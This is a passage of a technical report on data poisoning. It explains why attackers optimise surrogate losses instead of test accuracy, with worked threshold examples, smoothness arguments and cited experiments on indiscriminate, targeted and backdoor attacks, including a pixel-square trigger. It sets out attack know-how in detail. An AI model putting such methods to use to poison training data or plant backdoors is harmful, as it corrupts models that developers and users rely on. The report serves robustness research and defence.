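# Surrogate objectives in data poisoning: why attackers do not optimise test accuracy directly

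## What a data poisoning attacker tries to optimise

Data poisoning means changing, adding or removing training samples to alter the model trained on them. Developers often gather training data from places they do not control, such as public web pages, user feedback or files that strangers upload. Anyone who can write to such a source has some influence over the model. The US standards body NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that generates signatures for computer worms. A better-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users but learned offensive statements instead. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists Tay among the signs that poisoning already happens in practice.

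An attacker can usually change only a few training samples, so choosing those changes well is an optimisation problem.

### The training set and the permitted edits

A training set $D = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)\}$ holds $N$ samples, each of which pairs features $x_i$, such as the pixel values of an image, with a label $y_i$, such as "cat". An attacker might change the features slightly, flip the label, or add, replace or delete whole samples.

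The attacker's access determines which of these edits are realistic. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) covers only added samples, on the grounds that editing existing ones would require breaking into the defender's database. The attacker may also be unable to control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where attackers can submit files to a threat intelligence platform but antivirus signatures supply the labels. An attack that leaves the labels alone is called clean-label poisoning.

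Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe the attacker's budget with three numbers: the attacker may alter at most $n$ samples, move each feature of those samples by at most $\epsilon$, and change each label by at most $\nu$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives pure label flipping, and $\nu = 0$ gives clean-label poisoning. They also consider a stronger attacker who may replace up to $n$ samples with any points in a bounded domain.

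Other researchers state the budget as a share of the training set. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker overwrite 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, provided that the pixel values stay in the valid range. The meaning of $\epsilon$ varies between papers, since some use it for this share and others for the distance that a sample may move. $\mathcal{T}(D)$ denotes the set of all training sets that the attacker can reach from $D$ within the budget, however the budget is defined.

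### From edited data to test errors

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its predictions. In neural networks, the parameters usually start at random values and are changed step by step to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model fits small batches of training samples. The training map $A$ represents this whole process as a function that takes a training set $D$ and returns the trained parameters $A(D)$.

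$A$ is a function only if everything apart from the data stays fixed, including the architecture, the number of steps and the random seed that sets the starting parameters and the order of the samples. Sosnin and colleagues assume all of this, and they also keep each poisoned sample at the original's position in the batches. Their guarantees therefore cover one seed at a time, and a real victim may well use another. Engstrom and colleagues retrain from a new random start on reshuffled data at every round of their attack, so the result depends less on any single run.

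Once the model exists, the natural yardstick is its accuracy on a test set, a collection of $m$ samples that played no part in training. Let $f(x; \theta)$ be the label that the model predicts for $x$. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average over the test set is one minus accuracy. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j; \theta') \neq y_j\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta' = A(D').$$

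In words, the attacker chooses, from all the training sets the budget allows, the one for which the trained model makes the most test errors. This is called a bilevel problem because the outer problem, choosing the data, depends on the solution of the inner problem, training the model. The edited samples don't appear in the sum and affect it only through $\theta'$, so the attacker has to know or estimate how changes to the data affect the trained model.

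Many papers write the inner level as a minimisation, $\theta' \in \arg\min_\theta L(D', \theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss. This is equivalent to $\theta' = A(D')$ if the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) studies logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a penalty on large coefficients, a combination that guarantees exactly one solution. A neural network's loss is not guaranteed to have a single minimum, and training may stop before reaching any minimum, so $A(D')$ is the more accurate notation for networks.

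The attacker usually cannot see the test set. Lu and colleagues point out that test data is often proprietary, and in the setting of Engstrom and colleagues the test samples have not yet been drawn from the population. The attacker therefore maximises the damage on a validation set, a clean sample of similar data, and hopes that it carries over. Researchers can check whether it does by keeping a separate test set. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) does this for a regression model, tuning the poisoned data against 100 validation samples and measuring the error on another 300.

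A second substitution, which often gets less notice, replaces classification error with a loss function. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, describe the outer level as maximising classification error on a clean validation set, but their formula maximises a loss function. Lu and colleagues likewise start from the aim of lower test accuracy and then write down a loss such as cross-entropy. A training set that maximises one of these quantities need not maximise the other.

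### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

Poisoning attacks differ in what the outer level counts.

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test distribution, as in the formula above. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and others call it "untargeted" or "accuracy-degrading". The crudest version needs no optimisation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave randomly chosen images of handwritten digits random wrong labels and retrained three simple classifiers. With 20% of 8,000 training labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.1% to 83.0%, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. So random edits can do little damage even when there are many of them, and Lu and colleagues report that label flipping often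 fails against deep networks as well.

A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen test samples and leave the rest unchanged. For example, an attacker might want a spam filter to let through one particular message, so the outer objective concerns only that message. As Muñoz-González and colleagues set out, an attacker who wants a specific wrong answer minimises the loss on labels she has chosen, instead of maximising the loss. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes targeted poisoning as a "min-min" problem because the attacker and the trainer both minimise a loss.

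A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can later add to any input. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a 3-by-3-pixel white square onto the corner of some training digits and relabelled them as zeros. With 5% of the training set poisoned, logistic regression kept its 90% accuracy on clean digits but classified 98.6% of nonzero digits as zeros when they carried the square. The outer objective here is the number of successes on triggered inputs, so a test on clean data would not have revealed the attack.

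The rest of this report mainly covers indiscriminate attacks, and discusses targeted attacks where the evidence concerns them. Engstrom and colleagues consider the indiscriminate case strictly harder than the other two, because the attacker has to degrade predictions on samples she has never seen.

### Gradients, smoothness and losses

Most methods for this problem rely on gradients. Suppose that $z$ lists every number the attacker may change, such as the pixel values of the poisoned images, and that $F(z)$ is the attacker's objective after training. The gradient $\nabla F(z)$ lists, for each entry of $z$, how fast $F$ changes when that entry moves slightly. Taken together, these rates point in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient ascent takes repeated small steps in that direction,

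$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \, \nabla F(z),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and after each step moves any value that has left the permitted range back into it. Gradient descent, the basis of ordinary training, subtracts the gradient instead.

A gradient is a local measurement, so it helps only if it stays roughly right over the length of a step. Smoothness makes this precise. A function is $\beta$-smooth at $z$ if

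$$\|\nabla F(z) - \nabla F(z')\| \le \beta \, \|z - z'\| \quad \text{for all } z',$$

meaning that the gradient cannot change faster than a rate $\beta$. A gradient ascent step of size $1/\beta$ then raises $F$ by at least $\|\nabla F(z)\|^2 / 2\beta$. With a small $\beta$ the attacker can take long steps and trust them. With a very large one the safe step shrinks almost to nothing, and a function that jumps has no finite $\beta$ at all. Test accuracy belongs with the functions that jump, and between jumps it is flat.

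Losses avoid this problem, and they are easiest to compare through the margin. With two classes, the true label is $s = +1$ or $s = -1$, and the sign of the model's raw score $g(x; \theta)$ decides the predicted class. The margin is $m = s \cdot g(x; \theta)$. It is positive when the model classifies the sample correctly and near zero close to the decision boundary. With more than two classes, a common definition is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Sign conventions vary, and Costa and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their margin is positive when the model is wrong.

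The hinge loss, which support vector machines use for training, is $\max(0, 1 - m)$. It is zero when the margin is at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. It has a kink at $m = 1$, so it is not smooth, but its slope is nonzero for every sample with a margin below 1. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. With two classes and a logistic model, it equals $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, also known as the logistic loss, which is smooth everywhere. The table gives all three losses at four margins.

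| Margin $m$ | Prediction | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | wrong | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| −3 | wrong | 1 | 4 | 3.05 |

Hinge loss and cross-entropy keep rising as a prediction that is already wrong becomes more wrong. The 0-1 loss stays at 1.

### Three meanings of "surrogate"

The poisoning literature uses "surrogate" for several kinds of stand-in, and a single attack can involve all of them.

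A surrogate objective is a quantity that the attacker optimises in place of the one they care about. In the standard case, the attacker maximises cross-entropy on a validation set instead of the number of test errors.

A surrogate model stands in for a victim model that the attacker cannot see. The attacker trains her own model, computes the poisoned samples against it and relies on them to work on the victim model too, a property called transfer. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish between cases where the attacker knows the learning algorithm but has to collect similar data and cases where she has the data but has to guess the algorithm. Most poisoning attacks on unseen models used surrogates when Cinà and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022.

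A surrogate training procedure replaces the training map itself, usually because the attacker's choices are discrete. Engstrom and colleagues faced this problem when selecting good training data rather than poisoning it. They had to choose how many copies of each sample to include, with zero meaning deletion, and a derivative cannot be taken with respect to a whole number. They therefore defined a procedure that trains as usual except at one chosen step, where it adds $\sum_i z_i \, \ell(x_i; \theta)$ to the loss. Here $\ell(x_i; \theta)$ is the training loss on sample $i$, and $z_i$ is a weight that can take any real value. When every $z_i$ is zero, this procedure is the same as ordinary training, and the derivative with respect to $z_i$ estimates the effect of including slightly more of sample $i$. An attacker who edits only pixels does not need this surrogate, because pixel values already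 vary continuously.

Surrogate models and surrogate objectives solve different problems. An attacker with complete knowledge of the victim does not need a surrogate model but may still need a surrogate objective, because an error count is not smooth even when the attacker knows the training procedure.

### Who solves the problem

Much of the published work on data poisoning comes from researchers who want to know how robust a training pipeline is. They commonly assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. Few real attackers do, but the assumption gives a worst case for judging defences. Some data owners solve a related problem, altering their own images so that nobody can usefully train on them. Lu and colleagues note that critics say this protection gives a "false sense of security". Specialists in optimisation use poisoning simply as a test problem, as in *Efficient Bilevel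 Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026).

Measuring robustness requires bounds from two sides. Any known attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, while a certificate proves an upper bound that no attack within the budget can exceed. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes such certificates, which can overstate the danger. Sosnin and colleagues close the gap between the bounds by solving the attacker's problem exactly, but so far only for small linear models.

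For larger models, the evidence therefore depends on the attacks that people find, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable pipeline look safe. With 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images under the attacker's control, the strongest earlier method that Engstrom and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their own method, which follows the gradient of the validation loss through all of training, lowered it from 92% to 78%. They had adjusted the training procedure to make those gradients usable, but the same poisoned images still lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under an ordinary procedure.

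## Why test accuracy has no useful gradient in the training data

When the attacker's objective is the number of test errors, gradient ascent almost never has a direction to follow. The argument has four steps:

1. Accuracy on $m$ test samples can take only $m+1$ values: $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$.
2. Accuracy changes only when a test sample crosses the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels.
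3. By the chain rule, the derivative of accuracy with respect to the training data is therefore zero wherever it exists, however smoothly the trained model responds to the data.
4. Gradient ascent on the error count therefore does not move.

### A staircase with six test points

In a simple example, a classifier has one parameter, a threshold $t$, and assigns points below $t$ to class 0 and points above it to class 1. The training points are 0, 1 and 2 for class 0 and 6, 7 and 8 for class 1. Training sets $t$ halfway between the two class means, 1 and 7, so $t = 4$. The test points are 1, 3 and 3.8 for class 0 and 4.5, 5.5 and 7 for class 1, and the classifier gets all six right.

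If the attacker moves the training point at 2 by a distance $d$, the mean of class 0 becomes $1 + d/3$, so the threshold becomes $t = 4 + d/6$.

| Shift $d$ | Threshold $t$ | Test points the classifier gets wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −18 to −6 | 1 to 3 | 3 and 3.8 | 4/6 |
| −6 to −1.2 | 3 to 3.8 | 3.8 | 5/6 |
| −1.2 to 3 | 3.8 to 4.5 | none | 6/6 |
| 3 to 9 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 4.5 | 5/6 |
| 9 to 18 | 5.5 to 7 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 4/6 |

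Accuracy is a step function of $d$. It is constant around $d = 0$, where the attacker starts, and falls in steps on either side. The gradient at $d = 0$ is zero, so the attacker cannot learn from it that moving the point slightly more than 1.2 to the left would cause an error.

The threshold moves by 1/6 of any shift in the training point, so a loss that depends on the distance between the test points and the threshold changes too. If that distance is used as the margin, the average cross-entropy over the six test points has a slope of about −0.0044 at $d = 0$. The slope is small, but gradient ascent on this loss would move the training point left, towards the nearer edge of the range where accuracy is constant.

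### Checking each step

Test accuracy counts correct predictions, so it changes only in jumps. Between jumps it is flat and its gradient is zero, however large the test set. A larger test set only makes the jumps smaller. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, one image changes accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points, so a plot of accuracy can easily look smooth.

Step 1 is almost enough on its own. If a function has a derivative at a point, it is continuous there, so its values close enough to that point differ from the current value by less than $1/m$. The only permitted value in that range is the current one, so the function is constant nearby and its derivative is zero. This holds for any training procedure, smooth or not.

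A classifier usually picks the label with the highest score. If the scores vary continuously with the parameters and one label scores strictly higher than the rest, a small enough change in the parameters cannot alter the prediction. Accuracy can therefore jump only where a test sample lies exactly on a decision boundary. Crossing a boundary doesn't always change accuracy, since a sample may go from one wrong class to another, or one sample may become wrong just as another becomes right.

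Accuracy also changes in jumps in problems unrelated to data poisoning. *Polynomial diagrams for microstructure modelling* (2026) fits a geometric model to an image of the grains in a material, and measures accuracy as the share of pixels assigned to the correct grain. The paper describes the map from the model's parameters to this accuracy as "typically discontinuous", which makes accuracy hard to maximise directly.

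For step 3, let $z$ again be the numbers the attacker may change and $A(z)$ the parameters that training produces from the edited data. Where $A$ is differentiable and no test sample is on the boundary, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z \,\mathrm{Acc}(A(z)) = \left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{Acc}(\theta)\Big|_{\theta = A(z)} = 0,$$

because the last factor is zero. Better computation of the first factor cannot help. Methods that differentiate through training start from the gradient of the objective at the finished model and multiply it by the derivative of each training step, from last to first. If they start from zero, they end with zero after any number of steps. Engstrom and colleagues therefore require an objective that is differentiable in the model's parameters. So do Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy,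 Diverse Sources*, who apply the same approach to models with billions of parameters.

Step 4 follows because adding a multiple of zero to $z$ leaves it unchanged. Using only the sign of the gradient, as Engstrom and colleagues do in their attack, doesn't help, because the sign of zero is zero.

The argument does not cover methods that compare accuracy at two separate points. In the example, training at $d = 0$ and again at $d = -2$ reveals the drop. But each comparison needs another training run, and the poisoned images in Engstrom and colleagues' attack contain about three million adjustable numbers (1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Estimating the gradient once by changing each number slightly in turn would take about three million runs, and most of the differences in accuracy would probably be zero.

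Papers that replace accuracy with a surrogate usually give the reason that accuracy is discontinuous. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) gives this reason for attacks on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (Xie, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) gives it for a method of training classifiers. The flat stretches between the jumps are arguably a bigger problem, because a gradient method almost never lands exactly on a jump but meets a zero slope everywhere else. Gradient methods can handle the kink in the hinge loss, for instance, because the slope on one side of it is informative.

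### Expected accuracy over all possible test samples

One objection is that the attacker cares about accuracy over the whole population that the test points come from, not just on a sample of six or 10,000. Population accuracy can be smooth.

The objection is correct. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that their test points follow continuous densities $p_0$ and $p_1$. The expected error at threshold $t$ is

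$$E(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_t^{\infty} p_0(x)\,dx + \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-\infty}^{t} p_1(x)\,dx, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_1(t) - p_0(t)\big).$$

Slightly raising the threshold turns some class 1 points into errors and corrects some class 0 points. The slope of the expected error is the difference between these two rates. An attacker who knew both densities could run gradient ascent on the expected error directly.

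In practice, the attacker has a finite validation set. As the set grows, measured accuracy approaches the smooth curve of expected accuracy, but its gradient does not approach the curve's gradient. Each sample contributes a gradient of zero, so the average is zero for any number of samples. Adding samples makes the steps in measured accuracy smaller and more numerous, but each step stays flat. For a smooth loss, the average of the sample gradients does approach the gradient of the expected loss, which is why ordinary training on small batches works.

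The attacker could instead take a larger step and count how many validation samples cross the boundary. If the crossings are roughly independent, their number fluctuates by about its square root, so an estimate within 10% needs around 100 crossings. With 10,000 validation samples, the step would have to change accuracy by one percentage point, and the attacker would need a separate estimate for every direction in which she can edit the data.

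There is also a theorem on this point. As *Automatic measurement of vowel duration via structured prediction* (2016) reports, McAllester and colleagues showed in 2010 that the expected loss has a gradient in the model's parameters even if the outputs are discrete, provided that the inputs are continuous. Let the score of label $y$ for input $x$ be $w \cdot \phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $w$ holds the model's parameters. Then

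$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x, \hat{y}_\varepsilon) - \phi(x, \hat{y})\big]}{\varepsilon}.$$

$\hat{y}$ is the label with the highest score, and $\hat{y}_\varepsilon$ is the label with the highest score after adding $\varepsilon$ times each label's loss to its score. The 0-1 loss adds $\varepsilon$ to the score of every wrong label, so the predicted label changes only for samples within about $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (2015) extends the result to neural networks, again for an expectation over the data distribution.

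The threshold example shows how the formula goes wrong with a finite sample. Let the difference between the two scores be the distance from the threshold. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2, no test point changes label and the estimate is zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the point at 3.8 changes label, and the estimate correctly favours a lower threshold. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the point at 4.5 changes label as well, and the two contributions cancel. The limit makes sense for a population with continuous densities, which has samples arbitrarily close to the boundary. With a finite sample, the attacker has to stop at some positive $\varepsilon$, and the estimate depends on the value she picks.

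Random predictions can also make the objective smooth. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows how to differentiate the expected loss of a model that draws its label at random from its predicted probabilities, even when the loss is discrete. With the 0-1 loss, the expected loss on a sample is one minus the probability of the correct label, which varies smoothly with the parameters. But most classifiers output the most probable label instead of drawing one, so for an attack on them, this expected loss is a surrogate objective.

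### Expected accuracy over random seeds

A related objection is that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's random seed should care about average accuracy over the seeds the victim might use. This average can also be smooth in the training data, even with a fixed test set.

Suppose the seed shifts the threshold in the example by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. Accuracy is still a staircase in $d$ for each seed, but the steps occur at slightly different values of $d$. Averaging over all seeds gives a smooth curve that falls from 95.0% at $d = 0$ to 92.1% at $d = -1$.

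The gradient is zero for every seed, so averaging gradients over seeds does not recover the slope of this curve. Comparing average accuracies at two settings works in principle, but the noise is large. With independent seeds, the attacker needs about 65 training runs at each setting before the difference of 2.9 percentage points exceeds twice its standard error. Those 130 or so runs give only one comparison along one direction. Reusing the same few seeds at both settings reduces the noise, but the average accuracy is then a step function again, with only a few more steps than before.

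Research on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training samples, has run into the same difficulty with smooth losses. *f-INE* (2025) shows that three widely used methods for scoring training samples' influence give inconsistent results when only the order of the data changes. One sample's score differed greatly between two orders. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the error of any prediction about a retrained model into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from the randomness of training, which no method can affect. They remove the second part by fixing the seed, so they predict how one specific model would have turned out on different data. They point out that averaging such predictions over seeds gives a prediction for the learning algorithm as a whole. An attacker can average the gradients of a smooth loss in the same way.

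Even the exact average over training runs would miss some effects of training examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement across runs without necessarily changing its mean.

### When the training map is not smooth

Smoothness can fail in the error count, in the map from training data to trained model, or in the attacker's edits, when these are discrete. Replacing the error count with a surrogate loss fixes only the first of these problems.

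The map from training data to trained parameters is sometimes differentiable. *NoiseRater* (2026), a paper on training generative models, includes a proof for training losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Such a loss has a locally unique minimum, which moves differentiably as the outer variables change. The penalised logistic regression that Costa and colleagues study is strongly convex, so its coefficients respond smoothly to small changes in the features of the training samples, but its test accuracy still changes only in jumps.

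A support vector machine behaves differently. In its simplest form it puts the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the classes. On the six training points from before, this gap runs from 2 to 6, so the threshold is again 4. The points at 2 and 6 are the support vectors, the only training points that affect the boundary. If the attacker moves the point at 2 by $d$, the threshold becomes

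$$t = \begin{cases} 4 + d/2 & \text{if } -1 \le d < 4, \\ 3.5 & \text{if } d < -1. \end{cases}$$

At $d = -1$ the moving point passes the one at 1, which becomes the new support vector. For $d < -1$, the moving point has no effect on the model. Replacing accuracy with cross-entropy does not solve this, because cross-entropy is also flat there, with a kink at $d = -1$.

Decision trees can change discontinuously as the training data changes. At each branch, the tree-building algorithm picks the feature and cut-off that best separate the training samples. If two features do this almost equally well, a tiny edit to the data can change which one the algorithm picks, and everything below that branch then changes too.

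Training a neural network involves no such explicit choices, but it can amplify small differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment that changed one randomly chosen weight in a network's first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows and kept everything else the same. The trained models' performance then varied about as much as it did with any other source of randomness, such as a new seed. This held for image classification on CIFAR-10 and for language modelling.

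The effect of a small change depends heavily on when in training it occurs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small perturbations during an early "chaotic" phase reliably make otherwise identical training runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar transition, after which the same kind of perturbation has much less effect. These experiments perturbed the weights rather than the data, but an edited training sample also changes the weights as soon as its batch is processed. In a run that passes through the data several times, every sample is used in the first pass, so poisoned samples probably act during the sensitive phase too.

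The number of training steps also matters in theory. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) bounds how fast the gradient of a validation loss can change when it is computed through $K$ training steps. The bound contains the term $\gamma^{2K}$, where $\gamma$ is larger than 1 and grows with the step size. If $\gamma$ is 1.01 and $K$ is 1,000, $\gamma^K$ is already about 21,000. The bound also grows with the size of the gradient at the end of training, so it may not be finite. It concerns settings that a model learns across many tasks, not edits to training samples, and actual training may stay far below it. But it shows how many smooth training steps can combine into a function whose gradient changes too fast to be useful.

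### Measuring the smoothness of training

Engstrom and colleagues ran into this problem when they computed metagradients, the derivatives of a trained model's loss with respect to its training data or settings. For standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. They were differentiating a smooth objective, so the error count cannot have been the cause.

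They proposed a measure of the problem called metasmoothness. The usual definition of smoothness compares gradients at all possible pairs of points, which is infeasible when each point is a training run. It also relies on computed metagradients, which may themselves be wrong. Metasmoothness needs only three training runs and no metagradients. Pick a direction $v$ in which to edit the data and a small step $h$, train on $z$, $z + hv$ and $z + 2hv$, and compute

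$$S_{h,v}(F; z) = \left| \frac{F(z + 2hv) - 2F(z + hv) + F(z)}{h^2} \right|,$$

where $F$ is the objective after training. The formula compares the change over the first step with the change over the second. If the two are equal, $F$ looks like a straight line at this scale and $S$ is zero. Large values mean that the slope at $z$ is a poor guide even a short distance away.

When the formula is applied to the staircase from $d = 0$ with $h = 0.5$, all three accuracies are 6/6, so $S$ is zero and accuracy appears perfectly smooth. If an edge falls between the last two of the three points, $S$ is $1/(6h^2)$, or about 1,667 for $h = 0.01$. A low $S$ therefore means that the gradient is stable, but a stable gradient is no use to the attacker if it is zero.

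Since raw values of $S$ are hard to interpret and depend on the objective, Engstrom and colleagues mostly use a second version that looks only at the model's parameters. If $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$ are the parameters from the three runs, the score is

$$\hat{S} = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_k d_k}\, \mathrm{sign}(\theta_{h,i} - \theta_{0,i})\, \mathrm{sign}(\theta_{2h,i} - \theta_{h,i}), \qquad d_i = |\theta_{2h,i} - \theta_{0,i}|.$$

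Each parameter counts as $+1$ if it moves in the same direction over both steps and $-1$ if it reverses, with more weight on parameters that end up further from where they started. The score $\hat{S}$ is 1 if every parameter keeps its direction. It would be close to 0 if the edits led to three unrelated models, because the middle model's value would lie between the other two for only a third of the parameters, but these would carry twice the average weight of the rest. A high $\hat{S}$ is good, unlike a high $S$. The threshold classifier from the first example scores 1, even though its accuracy has no useful gradient.

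To test different designs, Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard designs were not metasmooth. Several changes helped:

- making the network wider;
- placing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values across each batch, before the activation functions and not after them;
- scaling down the network's final output.

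Batch size also mattered. The poisoning experiments used a final output divided by 10 and average pooling in place of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image. Average pooling makes intuitive sense here, because a tiny edit can change which value is the largest but shifts an average only slightly.

The most metasmooth designs were nearly as accurate as the best ones, which were not always metasmooth themselves. More importantly, metagradient ascent on the validation loss worked better for designs with higher metasmoothness scores. This is good evidence that roughness in the training map was the obstacle, although each score came from one random direction at one starting point, and the search covered a fixed list of changes to one network.

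Language models needed a different fix because Adam, the usual algorithm for training them, divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Engstrom and colleagues added a small constant under the root to keep the metagradients finite, and used metasmoothness to choose its size. Training became non-smooth again if the constant was too large, or if the learning rate was much too high or too low.

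Later work mostly assumes smoothness. Ilyas and Engstrom state that many standard training routines are not smooth in the weights given to training samples, and restrict their method to routines that are. Under a smooth routine, doubling a small increase in a sample's weight should roughly double the effect on the model. Their results suggest that this can hold well. After they removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the losses they had predicted from the gradient alone had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. But an attacker doesn't choose samples at random, and the linear prediction may fail for the edits that do the most damage.

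*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) again assumes that training is smooth when every source of randomness is fixed, both for the same network and for a language model with 92 million parameters. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) assumes metasmoothness for an average over randomly generated datasets. It also assumes a convex training loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

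In some experiments, Driss and colleagues divide training into as many as 20 segments and take metagradients through one segment at a time, instead of differentiating through the whole run. They say they do this to save computing resources, but shorter segments should also give small differences fewer steps in which to grow. However, results got significantly worse when the segments were only a few steps long.

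### Edits that cannot be made gradually

Some edits to the training data are discrete, such as deleting a sample, flipping a label, replacing a word or removing a link from a graph. For these edits, a derivative with respect to the data does not exist, even if the loss and the training map are smooth.

In the threshold example, deleting the training point at 2 moves the threshold from 4 to 3.75, while relabelling it as class 1 moves the threshold to 3.125. Either edit makes the classifier misclassify the test point at 3.8, but neither has intermediate steps, so the attacker has no slope to follow towards it.

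The usual remedy is to give samples continuous weights, as Engstrom and colleagues do when they select training data. *DataMIL* (2025) does the same for robot training data, with weights between 0 and 1. In their poisoning attack, Engstrom and colleagues similarly let each label be a probability distribution over the classes.

Such a relaxation makes the edits continuous but leaves the error count as it was. If the training point at 2 has weight $w$, the threshold is

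$$t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1 + 2w}{2 + w} + 7\right),$$

a smooth function of $w$. Accuracy nevertheless stays at 6/6 from $w = 1$ all the way down to $w = 1/7$, and only then drops to 5/6.

The attacker must also turn the relaxed solution back into a permitted edit, which can change the outcome. The slope of $t$ at $w = 1$ is 1/6, so a linear estimate puts the threshold after deletion at 3.83. Under this estimate, the test point at 3.8 stays on the correct side, but actually deleting the training point puts it on the wrong side.

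Geisler and colleagues attacked trained models by adding and removing links in the input graph while keeping the model's parameters fixed. They therefore did not have to account for how edits affect training, but both the edits and the error count were discrete. A graph with $n$ nodes has up to $n^2$ possible links, so there are too many combinations to try. They gave each potential edit a probability between 0 and 1, optimised these probabilities with gradients, and then drew a set of edits within the budget. They still had to replace accuracy with a differentiable loss, and the strength of the attack depended heavily on the choice of loss.

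## Optimising accuracy directly, without a surrogate

Test accuracy has zero gradient, which rules out gradient ascent, but other optimisation methods do not use gradients. An attacker can try the permitted edits one by one, write the whole attack as an integer program, or compare test accuracy at separate points. These methods can maximise the number of test errors directly, and they work on small problems. The computation they need grows so quickly with the size of the training set and the model that they soon become impractical.

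### Trying every permitted edit

The simplest direct method trains a model on every training set in $\mathcal{T}(D)$ and keeps the training set that causes the most errors. It finds the true optimum for any objective if the list of edits is finite.

Suppose the labels are binary and the attacker flips 5 labels among 100 samples. She can choose the samples in

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

ways, and each choice needs its own training run. A computer that trains 1,000 small linear models a second would finish in about 21 hours. With the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images that Engstrom and colleagues used, there are about $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose five images. At a million training runs a second, trying them all would take about 27 million years. The number of ways to choose 1,000 images, the actual budget in their attack, has more than 2,000 digits, and that ignores the question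 of what to do with each image.

Greedy search takes much less computation. The attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) retrains the classifier with each remaining flip in turn, keeps the flip that gives the highest validation error, and repeats. Choosing five flips among 100 samples this way takes 490 training runs, but choosing 1,000 among 40,000 would take about 39.5 million.

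Greedy search can also miss the best attack, and flat stretches in accuracy make this more likely. In the threshold example from the previous section, flipping any one of the six training labels causes exactly one test error, so the attacker cannot use the error count to choose between them. If she flips the point at 8 first, no second flip brings the total above one error, whereas flipping the points at 6 and 7 causes two. The position of the threshold could have guided her, since flipping the point at 6 moves it further than flipping the point at 8.

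Random search avoids the separate rounds. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) describes an attack that flips the labels of randomly chosen samples, retrains, and keeps the best poisoned set it has tried. Even this method ranks the sets by a loss, although it computes no gradient and could just as well count errors.

### Writing the attack as an integer program

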